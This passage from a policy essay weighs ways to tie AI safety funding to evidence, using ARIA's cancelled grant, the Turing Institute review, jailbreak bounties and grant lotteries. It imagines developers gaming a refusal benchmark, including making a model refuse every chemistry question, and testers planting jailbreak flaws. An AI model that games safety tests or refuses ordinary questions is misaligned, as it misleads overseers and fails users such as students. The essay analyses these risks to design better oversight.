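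This rule keeps money away from untested ideas, but it doesn't check whether a proven method is working in a particular state. States must therefore also show improvement in at least four of six areas, such as child maltreatment and readiness for school, or risk losing the grant. Every state and territory passed in 2020, but some of the measures are undemanding, so this may not mean they were all doing well. One measure is the share of parents whom staff screened for depression. It was 81% in 2022, but that doesn't show whether fewer parents were depressed.

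The rule has no effect on the total budget either. In 2022 Congress scheduled annual funding to rise from $500 million in 2023 to $800 million in 2027. A large randomised trial had found benefits on some outcomes when children were about 15 months old, but the follow-up study that will compare benefits with costs only began in 2022, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Mother and Infant Home Visiting Program Evaluation (MIHOPE)*. Child Welfare Monitor's critical blog post *Home visiting more hype than hope* (2025) describes the evidence as modest effects among many findings of no effect.

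A similar rule would suit cyber defence, where many organisations need the same protection. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) summarises the National Cyber Security Centre's review of 337 incidents, which concluded that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. It would therefore make sense to spend most of a defence budget on basic measures that have cut break-ins elsewhere. The centre could keep a list of approved measures and revise it every year. Security companies would try to get their products listed by submitting their own studies, so only independent studies should count.

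The rule would harm alignment research because hardly any method would qualify, and the money would go to methods that had worked on older models.

### How ARIA stopped an £18 million grant

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that develops tools for formal verification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its written specification.

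ARIA divided part of the programme into phases. Its *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited teams to prepare for a second phase, in which one organisation would win an £18 million grant to develop specialised AI systems that could use the tools. ARIA cancelled the second phase shortly before applications closed.

David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new leading model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same. He thought general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million was meant to achieve, so he would probably have chosen no winner. He told this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

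ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it later also dropped the second phase of its work on applications such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, gives a further reason for this change in the same source. She explains that the programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only with mathematical safety guarantees, but timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

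This is a good example of a public body changing its AI safety spending because of evidence, though the evidence was about how fast AI was improving, not what the programme had achieved. The money stayed in the programme, so the episode shows that ARIA can redirect funds but not that it would give them up. Everyone Dalrymple mentions as taking part in the decision worked for ARIA.

The decision was much easier because no team had yet won the grant. Nobody lost an existing job, although applicants lost the work they had put into their bids. By contrast, ITPro's *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* reported that UKRI cancelled funding for its airborne laboratory after spending £46 million of a £49 million budget (94%), when stopping could save little.

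Other AI safety funders could copy this by splitting large grants into stages and deciding in advance what would make them stop funding. Recipients could game the stages by setting themselves easy targets. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, applicants for the cancelled phase would have proposed their own technical milestones and then agreed them with ARIA's staff. An outside expert with no stake in whether the project continued would be a better judge of whether the milestones were hard enough and whether the team had met them.

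### Success criteria for the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, was a harder case because it already had staff and a £100 million funding agreement. In UKRI's 2026 *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, an independent panel found clear scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI said it would help the institute write a plan and a set of critical success factors by September 2026, which would then be independently assessed.

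On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money. It is unclear whether this review was the promised assessment of the September plan. "Positive progress" is also hard to interpret without a pass mark. UKRI did not give one in its original announcement, or say what would happen to the institute's funding if the plan fell short.

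The review also mixed performance with government priorities. The panel first recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. Ministers had been pressing for more defence work since 2025, when employees alleged that Peter Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding. In August 2025 the institute agreed to do more, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*. The panel may have reached its view independently, but an institute that moves into defence will look better aligned with government strategy even if its research doesn't improve.

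Similar criteria for AISI could cover how many serious flaws developers fix and how many government decisions its tests change. An outside team could collect a year's figures. AISI could raise the share of flaws that get fixed by reporting mainly easy ones, so outsiders would also have to judge how serious each flaw was. Ministers should publish how they will respond to a poor result before they see the figures.

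### Why paying for a benchmark score is riskier than paying for flaws

Governments can also pay after a result instead of before it. American states can put up to a quarter of their home-visiting grants into schemes that pay for outcomes. Britain's autumn 2026 Budget included a £15 million AI prize, though techUK says the prize will focus first on healthcare.

Suppose a government offers £1 million to any AI developer whose model refuses at least 93% of the 200 harmful requests in a safety benchmark. One developer has a model that would refuse 90% of such requests in the long run. The developer trains 20 slightly different versions, all equally safe, and submits the one that scores best. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best score will probably be almost 94% by luck alone, and the developer will win the money without having made its model any safer.

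It could also train the model on requests that resemble the test, or make the model refuse every question about chemistry. The first may do nothing against a new attack, and the second makes the model less useful to students. A secret test with new questions, a single attempt and a penalty for refusing harmless requests would help. But the government would still be paying for performance on a list of requests, and attackers can use requests that aren't on it.

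Paying people to find flaws is safer than paying for benchmark scores because AISI can check each claimed jailbreak by trying it. A false claim wastes some of AISI's time, but a misleading score could lead a minister to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

Testers could still split one jailbreak into ten reports, concentrate on trivial flaws or, in the worst case, conspire with a developer's employee to plant a flaw. AISI should therefore pay only once for each underlying weakness and pay more for serious ones. It should also limit how many reports it buys, because finding flaws does not fix them. According to techUK, the National Cyber Security Centre's review says that finding and manually patching every flaw cannot keep pace with automated discovery. AISI should pay most for reports that let a developer block a whole class of attacks.

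Funders could also pay for results that are proved mathematically. Dalrymple argues that a trusted proof checker is much harder to fool than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a team could still prove something easy or irrelevant. Ammann accepts that as AI produces more proofs, people will have to check the specifications and assumptions carefully. ARIA's 2026 funding call included a track for adversarial evaluation, which could help expose flaws in them.

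### Drawing lots between similar proposals

Reviewers can usually pick out the best and worst grant proposals but struggle to rank the ones in between. A funder can choose among those by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have done for some small grants. A lottery costs little to run, and the losers form a fair comparison group for the winners, which ordinary grant schemes lack.

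AISI would still have to make many grants to learn much from a lottery. Suppose it funded 200 of 400 similar proposals at random, and about a fifth of the projects in each group led to a method that a developer used. Chance alone could make the two groups differ by up to about 8 percentage points, so the lottery would detect only a fairly large effect. At £200,000 each, the 200 grants would cost £40 million, more than the whole £27 million Alignment Project. AISI would have to combine several rounds or work with other funders, and wait perhaps three years for results.

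Applicants could submit several versions of one idea to get more chances of winning, so AISI should allow one entry per team. Winners might exaggerate how widely developers have used their work. Assessors who do not know which teams won could check this by asking the developers.

UKRI is changing how it assesses grants from October 2026. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* lists eight measures, but a lottery is not among them. One measure is a trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions UKRI made. The trial can show whether AI agrees with human reviewers but, unlike a lottery, it can't show whether grants made a difference to the projects that received them.

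### Evaluators from outside

An outside evaluation can be cheap. UKRI hired the consultancy RSM to study about £300 million of quantum technology spending for £196,101, or 0.07% of the total, according to News Anyway's *UKRI evaluation finds £300 million quantum investment created 74 spinouts* (2026). RSM estimated benefits of £547 million against programme costs of £442 million. Some of those benefits are forecasts for 2030 to 2031, so the estimate could easily be too high.

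The study was also slow. UKRI awarded the contract in December 2024 and announced the findings, along with further quantum investments, in November 2026. A week earlier, the chancellor had set out another £138 million for buying quantum sensors. Ministers may have seen the results privately before then, but the public saw them too late to use them to question the Budget.

RSM was independent of the scientists but not of UKRI, which paid it. The National Audit Office would be more independent of AISI because it reports to Parliament. It could examine AISI's records, probably within a year. AISI might respond by keeping excellent records instead of improving its search for flaws, so auditors should repeat a sample of AISI's attacks.

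However, the National Audit Office cannot withdraw money. In the United States, airport officers kept watching passengers for signs of fear for seven years after the first critical audit of the practice. An audit of AISI would have more effect if the Treasury had to respond publicly before the next Spending Review.

### Paperwork, easy targets and frightened staff

All of these rules take time away from the work. By IFP's estimate for CAISI, a month of a technical employee's time costs about £22,000, which is 11% of the largest Challenge Fund grant. Small grants should therefore need only a short report, with AISI paying for a proper evaluation of the whole scheme. ARIA planned only light quarterly reports even for its £18 million grant.

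Favouring work that is easy to measure may be more damaging. If AISI's budget depended on the number of repairs, its managers would have good reason to look for common jailbreaks and neglect slower research on whether models hide their aims. Rules based on counts therefore suit jailbreak testing and cyber defence, but expert review is better for early alignment research, even though experts can be wrong.

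The biggest drawback of tying funding to evidence could be instability, because people who can test leading AI models can easily find better-paid jobs. If AISI had to pass an evaluation every year to keep its £60 million, some of its best staff might leave before the results arrived. When ARIA changed course, it reduced this problem by letting existing projects finish.

The British government could do something similar by guaranteeing AISI's original budget until March 2030 and attaching conditions to part of the extra £120 million. A bad evaluation would then slow AISI's growth without threatening the jobs of current staff.
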